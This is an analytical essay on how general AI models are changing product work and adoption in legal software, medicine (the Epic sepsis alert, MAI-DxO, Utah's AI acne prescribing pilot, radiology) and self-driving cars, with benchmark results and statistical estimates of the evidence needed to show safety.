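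## Legal software: how much product work general models remove

A lawyer cannot test a contract the way a programmer tests code, so legal software has to give its users other reasons to trust it. Until recently, its developers also had to build nearly all of its intelligence themselves. Most of that intelligence now comes from a foundation model, which learns from broad data and can attempt many tasks from plain instructions. If little else remained to build, the product stage in law would almost disappear, and lawyers could use each better model as soon as it was released.

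### What a legal product used to require

In e-discovery, lawyers search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Older software needed them to label a sample of documents as relevant or not, then trained a statistical model on the labels to rank the rest. The same model could not find termination clauses in contracts. That task required new labeled examples, a second model and usually another screen where lawyers could correct the model's mistakes.

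A lawyer can now describe either task to a general model in a sentence or two. The saving is probably largest for tasks such as summarising, translating, searching and redacting, which Narayanan calls information processing in his World Bank slides. He puts legal argument and interpretation in a separate group that needs creativity, reasoning and judgment.

Much of the product work remains. The model needs current case law, and the best-organised collections belong to publishers who charge for them. Somebody has to check that each cited source exists and supports the claim. A firm must keep clients' documents confidential, sometimes from its own lawyers in another team. The tool has to work with the firm's document store and follow its preferred contract terms. A licensed lawyer is still responsible for work the model drafts.

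### General assistants enter legal work

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic announced 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. Each plugin adds instructions and tools for one kind of job. The legal plugin reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and tracked compliance. The following Tuesday, investors sold shares in legal publishers. Shares fell about 15% at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw case-law database, and 14% at RELX, which owns its rival LexisNexis, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* reports that this was RELX's steepest one-day fall since 1988.

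Few if any law firms could have adopted the plugin in two working days, so the sell-off is evidence only of what investors expected. DIGIT reported Anthropic's warning that licensed attorneys should review the plugin's analysis before anyone relied on it. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* describes a greater threat to Thomson Reuters' software for automating routine work than to its database.

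David Wong, the chief product officer of Thomson Reuters, made a similar distinction that March. *Legal AI is splitting in two* (Wong, 2026) discusses a widely shared screenshot in which Claude used Wikipedia when asked to review a contract. Wong blamed the system around the model, which had no legal database to search. He thought Anthropic's plugin was very good at work that doesn't rely on legal authority, such as comparing a contract with a company's standard terms, but could not replace a product built for legal research. He expected the plugin to hurt start-ups such as Harvey and Legora more than Thomson Reuters.

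Wong has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and his employer soon blurred the distinction. In May Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, a larger set of plugins and connections to other software. The Star's *Anthropic expands Claude's AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters customers could now search Westlaw's court records from inside Claude. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Thomson Reuters was both supplying data to Claude and selling products that competed with it.

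Claude for Legal also automates part of the customization that a software vendor's staff might once have done. According to ComplexDiscovery, each plugin begins with an interview about the team's standard positions, its house style and who must approve exceptions. Somebody at the firm still has to know the answers, which are often the unwritten practices that slow the final stage of adoption.

Lawyers' later requests help show where the bottleneck was. Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (October 2026) reports that legal teams' most common requests since May had been for simpler setup and easier ways to work with colleagues. The company responded with ready-made tools, including one that flags quotations that do not match their source, and with sharing settings that support barriers between teams. By then it had added more than 60 legal connections. Users' experience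 prompted these product improvements.

Sales have not yet fallen following the sell-off. Thomson Reuters' revenue rose by 10% to $1.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its data and software business for lawyers, tax experts and companies grew at a double-digit rate, according to trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026). Net profit fell, although adjusted earnings per share rose. Nine months is a short test, since law firms may be slow to cancel a research service they know.

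### Specialised products against general assistants

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran the clearest comparison of finished products in July 2025. It put 200 questions about American law to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the anonymised answers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* bases 50% of the score on accuracy, 40% on the quality of the cited sources and 10% on presentation.

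All four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialised products averaged 80% on accuracy alone, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources. ChatGPT did better on sources only when a question needed the latest information, which it could find on the open web.

The specialised products therefore had better citations but were no more accurate. Vals tested without follow-up prompts or workflow features, which may have hidden the advantages of products that guide a lawyer through several steps. The three biggest AI legal research platforms also did not take part (Ambrogi, 2025). The lawyers may have scored low partly because their shorter answers could miss elements the graders were looking for.

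A randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, found a similar pattern when people used the tools. Law students completed six legal tasks with the specialised product Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained invented material at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but also introduced invented material.

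Vendors report larger advantages. GC AI says its own product beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category of legal task on its *In-House Legal Bench*. This is weak evidence because the company designed the test and also uses it to improve the product.

Training a special model for law has worked less well than giving a general model legal sources. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that two legal models built on old base models averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on a Chinese test of writing court judgments, while Google's general Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 0.75. But the paper also introduces a legal model that scored 0.689 at citing the right law, compared with Gemini's 0.644. Legal training can still help, but a legal model becomes outdated when its base model does.

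### Nearly right answers

The newest tests are stricter. In 2024 Stanford researchers found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, for instance by inventing a citation. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also penalises answers that leave something out. Practising attorneys wrote 413 questions and listed what each answer had to contain, about nine requirements on average. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement and its sources pass a check. The 13 models tested could search the web and a free database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question.

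Harvey, a legal AI company recently valued at $11 billion, applies the same all-or-nothing rule to longer assignments that start from a client's files. Its public benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 requirements, according to LawSites (2026). Vals AI runs models on a separate set of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private.

| Test | Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
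|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 8.7% |
| Legal Research Bench, with tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% |
| Harvey's benchmark, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |

The Legal Research Bench averages give more weight to important requirements. The figures for Harvey's benchmark come from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

A model can meet 96% of the requirements and still fail most tasks because each task has many requirements. Tasks in Harvey's public set average roughly 60. A model that met each requirement independently with probability 0.963 would meet all 60 in about 10% of tasks (0.963^60). Gemini 4 Argon does better, presumably because its mistakes cluster in the harder tasks.

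Claude Opus 4.8 lost four-fifths of its passes when it had no tools to look things up, so it depends heavily on the software around it. But that software consisted of five general tools, and the case-law database was free. An expensive legal product may add less to a model than a basic search tool does.

Invented sources have also become a smaller part of the problem. Only 4.3% of runs met every requirement and then failed because of a source. Citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support is a subtler error. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) argues that this can be more dangerous than inventing a case, because everything looks credible until someone reads the passage. Alexander works on reliability at Thomson Reuters, which sells products meant to prevent such errors.

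All-or-nothing grading may make the answers look less usable than they are. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys grade the same items, pairs agreed 83.4% of the time, so another lawyer might accept an answer that failed. Neither leaderboard includes a score for human lawyers, who would surely miss some requirements too.

### Why passing the bar exam shows so little

In 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Narayanan objects in his slides that a lawyer's job "isn't to answer bar exam questions all day". He calls this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people use it to measure.

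For a human candidate, passing the exam is a reasonable sign of wider competence. Someone who passes has usually spent years at law school and can also interview a client, notice a missing document and ask a colleague for help, so the exam doesn't need to test those abilities. A language model can learn the exam material from text without gaining them, so the same score is much weaker evidence of wider competence.

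Alexander describes a more realistic task, in which a client sends its lawyer an antitrust complaint and asks what to do. The AI has to work out which facts matter, research the law on each claim, assess possible defences and write a memo that the client can understand. Unlike in most exam questions, the AI isn't told which legal issue is at stake.

In *LexRubric* (2026), which tests models on Chinese law, most of the strong models scored higher on judicial exam questions than on requests for legal advice. Legal Research Bench covers only questions with objective answers, as Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't test strategy, negotiation or advising a client under uncertainty.

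### Accuracy and reliability

If lawyers need dependable tools, it matters whether AI becomes more reliable as it becomes more capable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tried to measure reliability and capability separately. The paper tests for a gap between the two that Kapoor and Narayanan's own forecast partly depends on.

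The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because a rare disaster could barely affect an average.

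Their measure of consistent results is the average over all tasks of

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since its user at least knows what to expect. With four successes in five attempts, C is 0.36. With three in five, it is 0.04.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran every task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. The other simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors.

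Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Newer models' confidence estimates were more accurate, and the models broke fewer rules. They handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when only the wording of a request changed. On GAIA they got no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, an ability lawyers would need them to have to know which answers to check.

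The definition of consistency may explain part of this result. If an agent improves from one success in five attempts to three, its consistency score, C, falls from 0.36 to 0.04, though most users would prefer the improved agent. Consistency can therefore stall or fall while accuracy rises through the middle of its range, and must rise again as accuracy approaches 100%. This objection does not apply to the results on reworded requests or on recognising failure. But the benchmarks contain no legal work, and the study does not cover the models released in the autumn of 2026.

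Rabanser and colleagues add that the reliability a tool needs depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Lawyers who review every draft can adopt such a tool now, but they will save less time than its speed suggests because they have to find its mistakes.

### Thin layers or dependable systems

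One view is that applications are becoming thin layers over general models, since Anthropic can enter the legal market with plugins and lawyers can ask Claude to adapt its tools to their team. Another view is that the work has moved from building a model to making it dependable. A vendor no longer labels thousands of documents, but it has to connect sources, check citations and test the result on realistic tasks.

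Better models are doing some of this second kind of work too. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 fully answers 43.8% of the questions. By November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.8%, one question ahead of three other models, though more than two in five of its answers were still incomplete or wrong. The leaderboard gives every model the same kinds of search tools, so the 12-point gain within months came from better models alone. This counts against the claim that the stages move independently.

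Progress is less even on the longer assignments. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that in May the best model completed 7.1% of Harvey's private tasks, at about $51 each. In November the best model completed 27.1%, although Harvey and Vals had also corrected some tasks and improved the software around the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed only 5% in November, fewer than several much cheaper models. Vendors can't choose a model on general reputation alone, so choosing and testing models is also product work.

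The thin-layer view seems closer to the truth for routine contract work, where even Wong thinks a general assistant does well. For legal research, the need for dependable sources and checking still supports the second view. But the companies that do this work may change. Anthropic now builds citation checks, while Thomson Reuters went the other way and launched its own language model, Thomson, in August. Thomson Reuters (2026) says the model costs a fraction as much to train and run as comparable models.

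### Cheaper drafting and the price of legal services

Even a dependable tool might not make legal services cheaper, because opposing sides may produce more work to keep up with each other, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn. Suppose each side in a lawsuit spends $100,000: $40,000 on drafting, $20,000 on reading the other side's papers and $40,000 on everything else. If AI halves the cost of drafting a page and nobody writes more, each bill falls to $80,000. But if both sides file twice as many pages, drafting still costs $40,000, reading doubles to $40,000 and each bill rises to $120,000. AI could make reading cheaper too, but a judge would still have to deal with the longer filings.

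Regulation also limits price competition. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent clients in court, so a software company can't offer the whole service for less. A law firm can save time on contract review on its own, but making lawsuits cheaper may require opponents, courts and regulators to change too.

The argument is weaker for work with no opponent to keep up with, such as a simple will or a routine non-disclosure agreement. It also assumes that both sides already have lawyers. According to an Anthropic figure reported by Fortune, roughly 80% of civil litigants appear in court without a lawyer. AI could help many of them even if lawyers' fees never fall. But if landlords and debt collectors can also draft claims more cheaply, they may file more, and more people will need that help.

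## Medicine: strong test results and staged permission

A missed infection can kill a patient within days, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of risk slows AI adoption for good reason. One example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is a tool meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### The sepsis alarm

The sepsis tool came from Epic, a company that sells medical-records software. It calculated each patient's risk from the data in their record and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's products.

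Researchers often summarise such a model by its area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. AUCs also varied between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

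The best-known of these tests took place at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Mind Matters (2021) reproduces the counts. Of 38,455 patients, 2,552 had sepsis, and the tool flagged only 843 of them, missing the other 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis, so only 12% of its alerts were correct.

A much better model would still have produced many false alarms, because most patients do not have sepsis. If the tool had caught 80% of the cases with the same number of false alarms, it would have flagged 2,042 patients correctly and 6,128 wrongly, so three in four alerts would still have been false. Staff who see mostly false alarms tend to start ignoring the alerts.

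The low detection rate had a more basic cause. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In a test on old records, a model can score well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, but doctors learn nothing new from an alert based on those signs. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

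Epic disputed the 2021 findings, telling Pew Charitable Trusts for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. A contributor to AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* adds that such studies test a model in isolation, and that some hospitals had improved their results by adopting good procedures for using the alerts. This may be true, but reorganising sepsis care might have improved results even without the model.

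Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The new model is clearly better at ranking patients, but its performance still varied between institutions and staff faced many false alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and silence some of the alerts. The obstacle was originally the product itself, but is now partly the work each hospital must do to use it.

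Hospitals were not cautious with the first version of Epic's tool, though people often cite this case to show that caution is justified. The hospitals installed it before anyone outside Epic had published a proper test, and researchers found the fault when the tool was already in use.

### Are the models still simple and old?

The first Epic tool used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that consequential predictions about people still relied mostly on simple, old models.

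As of 2026, the claim still seems reasonable for risk scores of this kind, which are still mostly purpose-built predictors, but it is no longer true of consequential medical decisions in general. American regulators have authorised many AI products that use neural networks to read scans. Ordinary clinics have also begun using language models, although usually with a clinician in charge.

A randomised trial in Kenya tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they typed and warn them about possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Across 16 clinics and 9,691 patients, the tool led to more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans, according to epocrates. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in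 the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tool may still have helped patients despite this result, because treatment failure was so rare that the trial could detect only a large effect. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 percentage points in the tool's favour to 0.8 against it. The trial therefore could not rule out that the tool prevents nearly a fifth of treatment failures. Settling the question would require many more patients, which is one reason good evidence in medicine arrives slowly.

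### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has produced some of the strongest test results so far. Science published the study in October 2026, and Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model compares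 the final diagnosis with the published one, and the researchers add up what the tests would have cost.

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that has a language model play five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the scaffold, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

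EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores from the *Science* study, which added a set of more typical emergency cases.

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with reference materials, 22% without | 47% |

An obvious objection to the 2025 version was that Nori and colleagues had forbidden their 21 physicians to look anything up. Allowing textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score considerably, but it was still less than half of the AI's. The emergency cases weaken another objection, that the system might be good only at medical puzzles.

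The study has other limits. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in practice they would refer many of the complex cases to a specialist. None of the original 304 patients was healthy or had only a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. In everyday practice, such a false diagnosis can lead to needless treatment. The gatekeeper also supplies clean written findings, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

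Much of the system's ability comes from the underlying model. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of the Science study, that stronger base models explain much of the improvement. In the 2025 version, o3 alone scored 78.6%. The basic form of MAI-DxO raised this only to 81.9%, but it cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. A better model therefore shortens the product stage in medicine, as it did in law.

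A strong test result does less to advance the steps that follow. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not announced a start date. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Google is already trying out its own system, AMIE, in real visits, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026).

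Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) covers a study in Science that gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients previously treated at Beth Israel. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at three points between arrival and admission. Because the records were real and had gaps, the test was harder to dismiss than a simulation. But the patients had already received their care, so the study could not show whether using the model would have improved their outcomes.

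### Acne in Utah

While researchers were testing AI on the hardest cases in medicine, Utah allowed it to make decisions on some of the easiest. A pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Prices start at $4.99 a month. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

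| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week |

The legal basis is a contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain licensing rules for twelve months. It covers only the services in Nolla's proposal and is not a state endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes, and it may not sell patients' data.

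The bottleneck for this pilot was permission. Choosing an acne cream from a short list probably does not require a frontier model, so a more capable one would not have let the pilot start much sooner. Utah created a way to relax its rules quickly for a limited trial. This is close to the institutional reform that Kapoor and colleagues now call for, and it suggests that the pace of legal change depends partly on how a state designs its rules.

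The staged review will find common errors and miss rare ones. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in ten, the physician would almost certainly notice within the first 100. If it harmed one in a thousand, there would be about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no case among the first 500 patients. This seems acceptable for acne creams, since serious harm should be very unlikely. The same schedule would be far too short for a drug that occasionally kills people, and a state extending the scheme to such drugs would need thousands of reviewed cases. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but a doctor has already chosen those drugs for the patient.

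### Notes spread faster than diagnoses

In medicine, AI that documents consultations has spread much faster than AI that makes clinical decisions. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to correct. The blog post *the deployment has already happened* (2026) reports that the health system Kaiser Permanente has introduced scribes across 40 hospitals in eight states. It also cites industry data from January 2026 in which two-thirds of hospitals using Epic's records software had ambient tools. These figures count every hospital that has deployed a scribe, even if many of its doctors ignore it.

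The American Medical Association's surveys ask doctors what they themselves use AI for.

| Use of AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed uses | 38% | 66% |
| Visit notes, charts or billing codes | 13% | 21% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% |

Surveys found that the share of doctors using AI for anything rose by 28 percentage points in one year, while the share using it for diagnosis rose by one point. The surveys predate the strongest diagnostic results, so they can't show how doctors have responded to the models of 2026.

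The difference between AI scribes and diagnostic tools makes sense given the capability-reliability gap. A scribe that saves time on paperwork is useful even if it makes mistakes, because the doctor was in the room and can correct a bad note in seconds. But checking a diagnosis may mean repeating the reasoning that produced it, and the doctor remains responsible for the outcome.

Malpractice law may begin to push in the other direction. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, regardless of how accurate the AI is, some doctors may follow it against their own judgment, and others may prefer not to consult it so that no disagreement is on record.

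### The radiologists who were not replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Radiology looked like an ideal case for AI because the images were already digital and a later diagnosis often showed whether a reading had been right.

Hinton was partly right about the technology, since many systems now read particular kinds of scan well. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) covers an international study of an AI model for detecting prostate cancer. Unlike the original sepsis tool, the model kept a high score on scans from outside its development data, with an AUC of 0.89.

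Hinton was wrong about employment. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since his forecast, to more than 400. That year, American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, but he still thought he had been right about the direction.

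In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. But most products look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan, so a department needs many of them to cover its work. Researchers who timed radiologists in Vancouver also found that they spent only 36% of their working hours reading images. If AI halved that time and changed nothing else, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day. Hospitals could easily use up that time by ordering more scans, which they have been doing anyway.

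We therefore can't use the history of radiology to predict how fast a fully general system would spread, because no such system existed. The history does show that an AI system's good score on a profession's most visible task is a poor guide to how many people the profession will need.

### Protection or lag

Delay in medicine has two explanations. One is that hospitals and regulators wait because testing finds real faults, as it did with the sepsis tool. The other is that institutions are slow for reasons unrelated to safety, and that patients die waiting for committees, insurers and software contracts.

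Breast screening provides some evidence for the second view. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a system that used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI-supported system detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial has not yet proved that the system saves lives. But if a health service short of radiologists ignored such a result for years, it would struggle to justify the delay as a way of protecting patients.

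A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a trial takes D years and always detects a harmful tool. Let p be the probability that the tool works, B the deaths it would prevent each year, H the deaths a faulty tool would cause each year, and T the number of years it would stay in use before anyone noticed. Then waiting for the trial is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × H × T > p × B × D

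In this example, a trial takes one year, a good tool prevents 100 deaths a year, and a bad tool causes 50 a year for four years before anyone notices. Waiting for the trial saves as many lives as it loses, on average, when p, the share of tools that work, is two-thirds. Waiting loses 80 lives and saves 40 if 80% of tools work, but loses 50 and saves 100 if only half do. The case for waiting is also weaker if hospitals monitor their tools closely, because they would stop using a faulty one sooner.

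Nobody can currently say what p is for medical AI. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three for their effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Neither explanation fits these figures well. Regulators have not blocked AI in general, since they have authorised well over a thousand products, but they have not protected patients by demanding proof of benefit either.

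Better evidence would come from hospitals that introduce the same tool at different times, in random order. If patients at the early hospitals do better, we can estimate how much the wait harmed patients at the others. Utah could also publish how often physicians overrule Nolla's AI and how often a second physician agrees with the decision to overrule it. If reviewers keep finding serious mistakes that earlier tests missed, the review is protecting patients. If they almost never do, and the state still keeps the same restrictions for years, the delay is mostly institutional. Hospitals could also record how many months a tool spends in testing and how many it spends waiting for a contract or a committee meeting, since only testing can reveal a fault.

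## Self-driving cars: learning that requires use

Americans drive about 90 million miles for each death on the road, so showing that a self-driving car is safe takes far more evidence than the 500 patients after which Utah plans to stop checking every acne prescription. This makes driving the best case for Narayanan's claim that adoption limits the speed of innovation. If AI must now learn by doing, developers can't improve it faster than people are willing to let it act.

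### From desert races to a taxi service

In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. Google hired several engineers from these races and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) dates the company's first driverless tests, in Phoenix, to 2017. According to Police1, Waymo's robotaxi service opened there in 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race.

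Waymo's fleet has 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026) and operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company says it provides more than half a million rides a week. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, it reported 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, but has announced no higher milestone since. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) predicted a million a week by the end of 2026.

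For most of the period since 2005, the bottleneck was building a car dependable enough to carry passengers, which is a problem of the product stage. Finding passengers does not seem to have been the main difficulty. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

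### Why practice was slow

The chess program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of training to surpass every human player. *Lab vs. Life*, by Steve Newman, contrasts this with Waymo's two decades of development. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess specify everything that can happen, and losing does no harm. Waymo has also driven billions of simulated miles, but its engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of or seen on the road.

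Some situations arise only once a service is large. Newman recalls that Waymo cars waiting between rides crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. A test with two or three cars probably wouldn't have revealed this.

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Newman, describe a feedback loop in which better technology let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. Safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. California's permit rules require this gradual expansion. A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 miles without one, before it can apply to offer a service, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

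A serious mistake can end the cycle of use and learning. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. A California State Assembly paper reports that 36 companies now hold permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58.

### How many miles are enough?

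In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let p be this death rate per mile. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n miles without a death. We can be 95% confident that a car is safer than that if its clean record would otherwise have had only a 5% chance:

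(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

This gives 275 million miles, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week by late November 2026. At that rate, it could cover the distance in less than a year. Deployment therefore speeds up both learning and the collection of evidence.

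If any deaths occur, the same test requires more miles. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Time at 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 46 weeks |
| 1 | 435 million | 73 weeks |
| 2 | 578 million | 96 weeks |

Waymo had driven just over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Its record includes at least one death, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo did nothing to cause that crash, but by this test the company had not yet driven enough miles to show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

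Proving a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose human drivers would have D deaths over some distance and the cars would have 20% fewer. The cars' death count would vary by chance by about √(0.8D), and the difference of 0.2D must be about 1.645 times that to give 95% confidence. D is then about 54, which implies 5 billion miles, or 16 years at Waymo's current pace. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes the same mileage to RAND, but criticises such methods as inaccurate when crashes are few.

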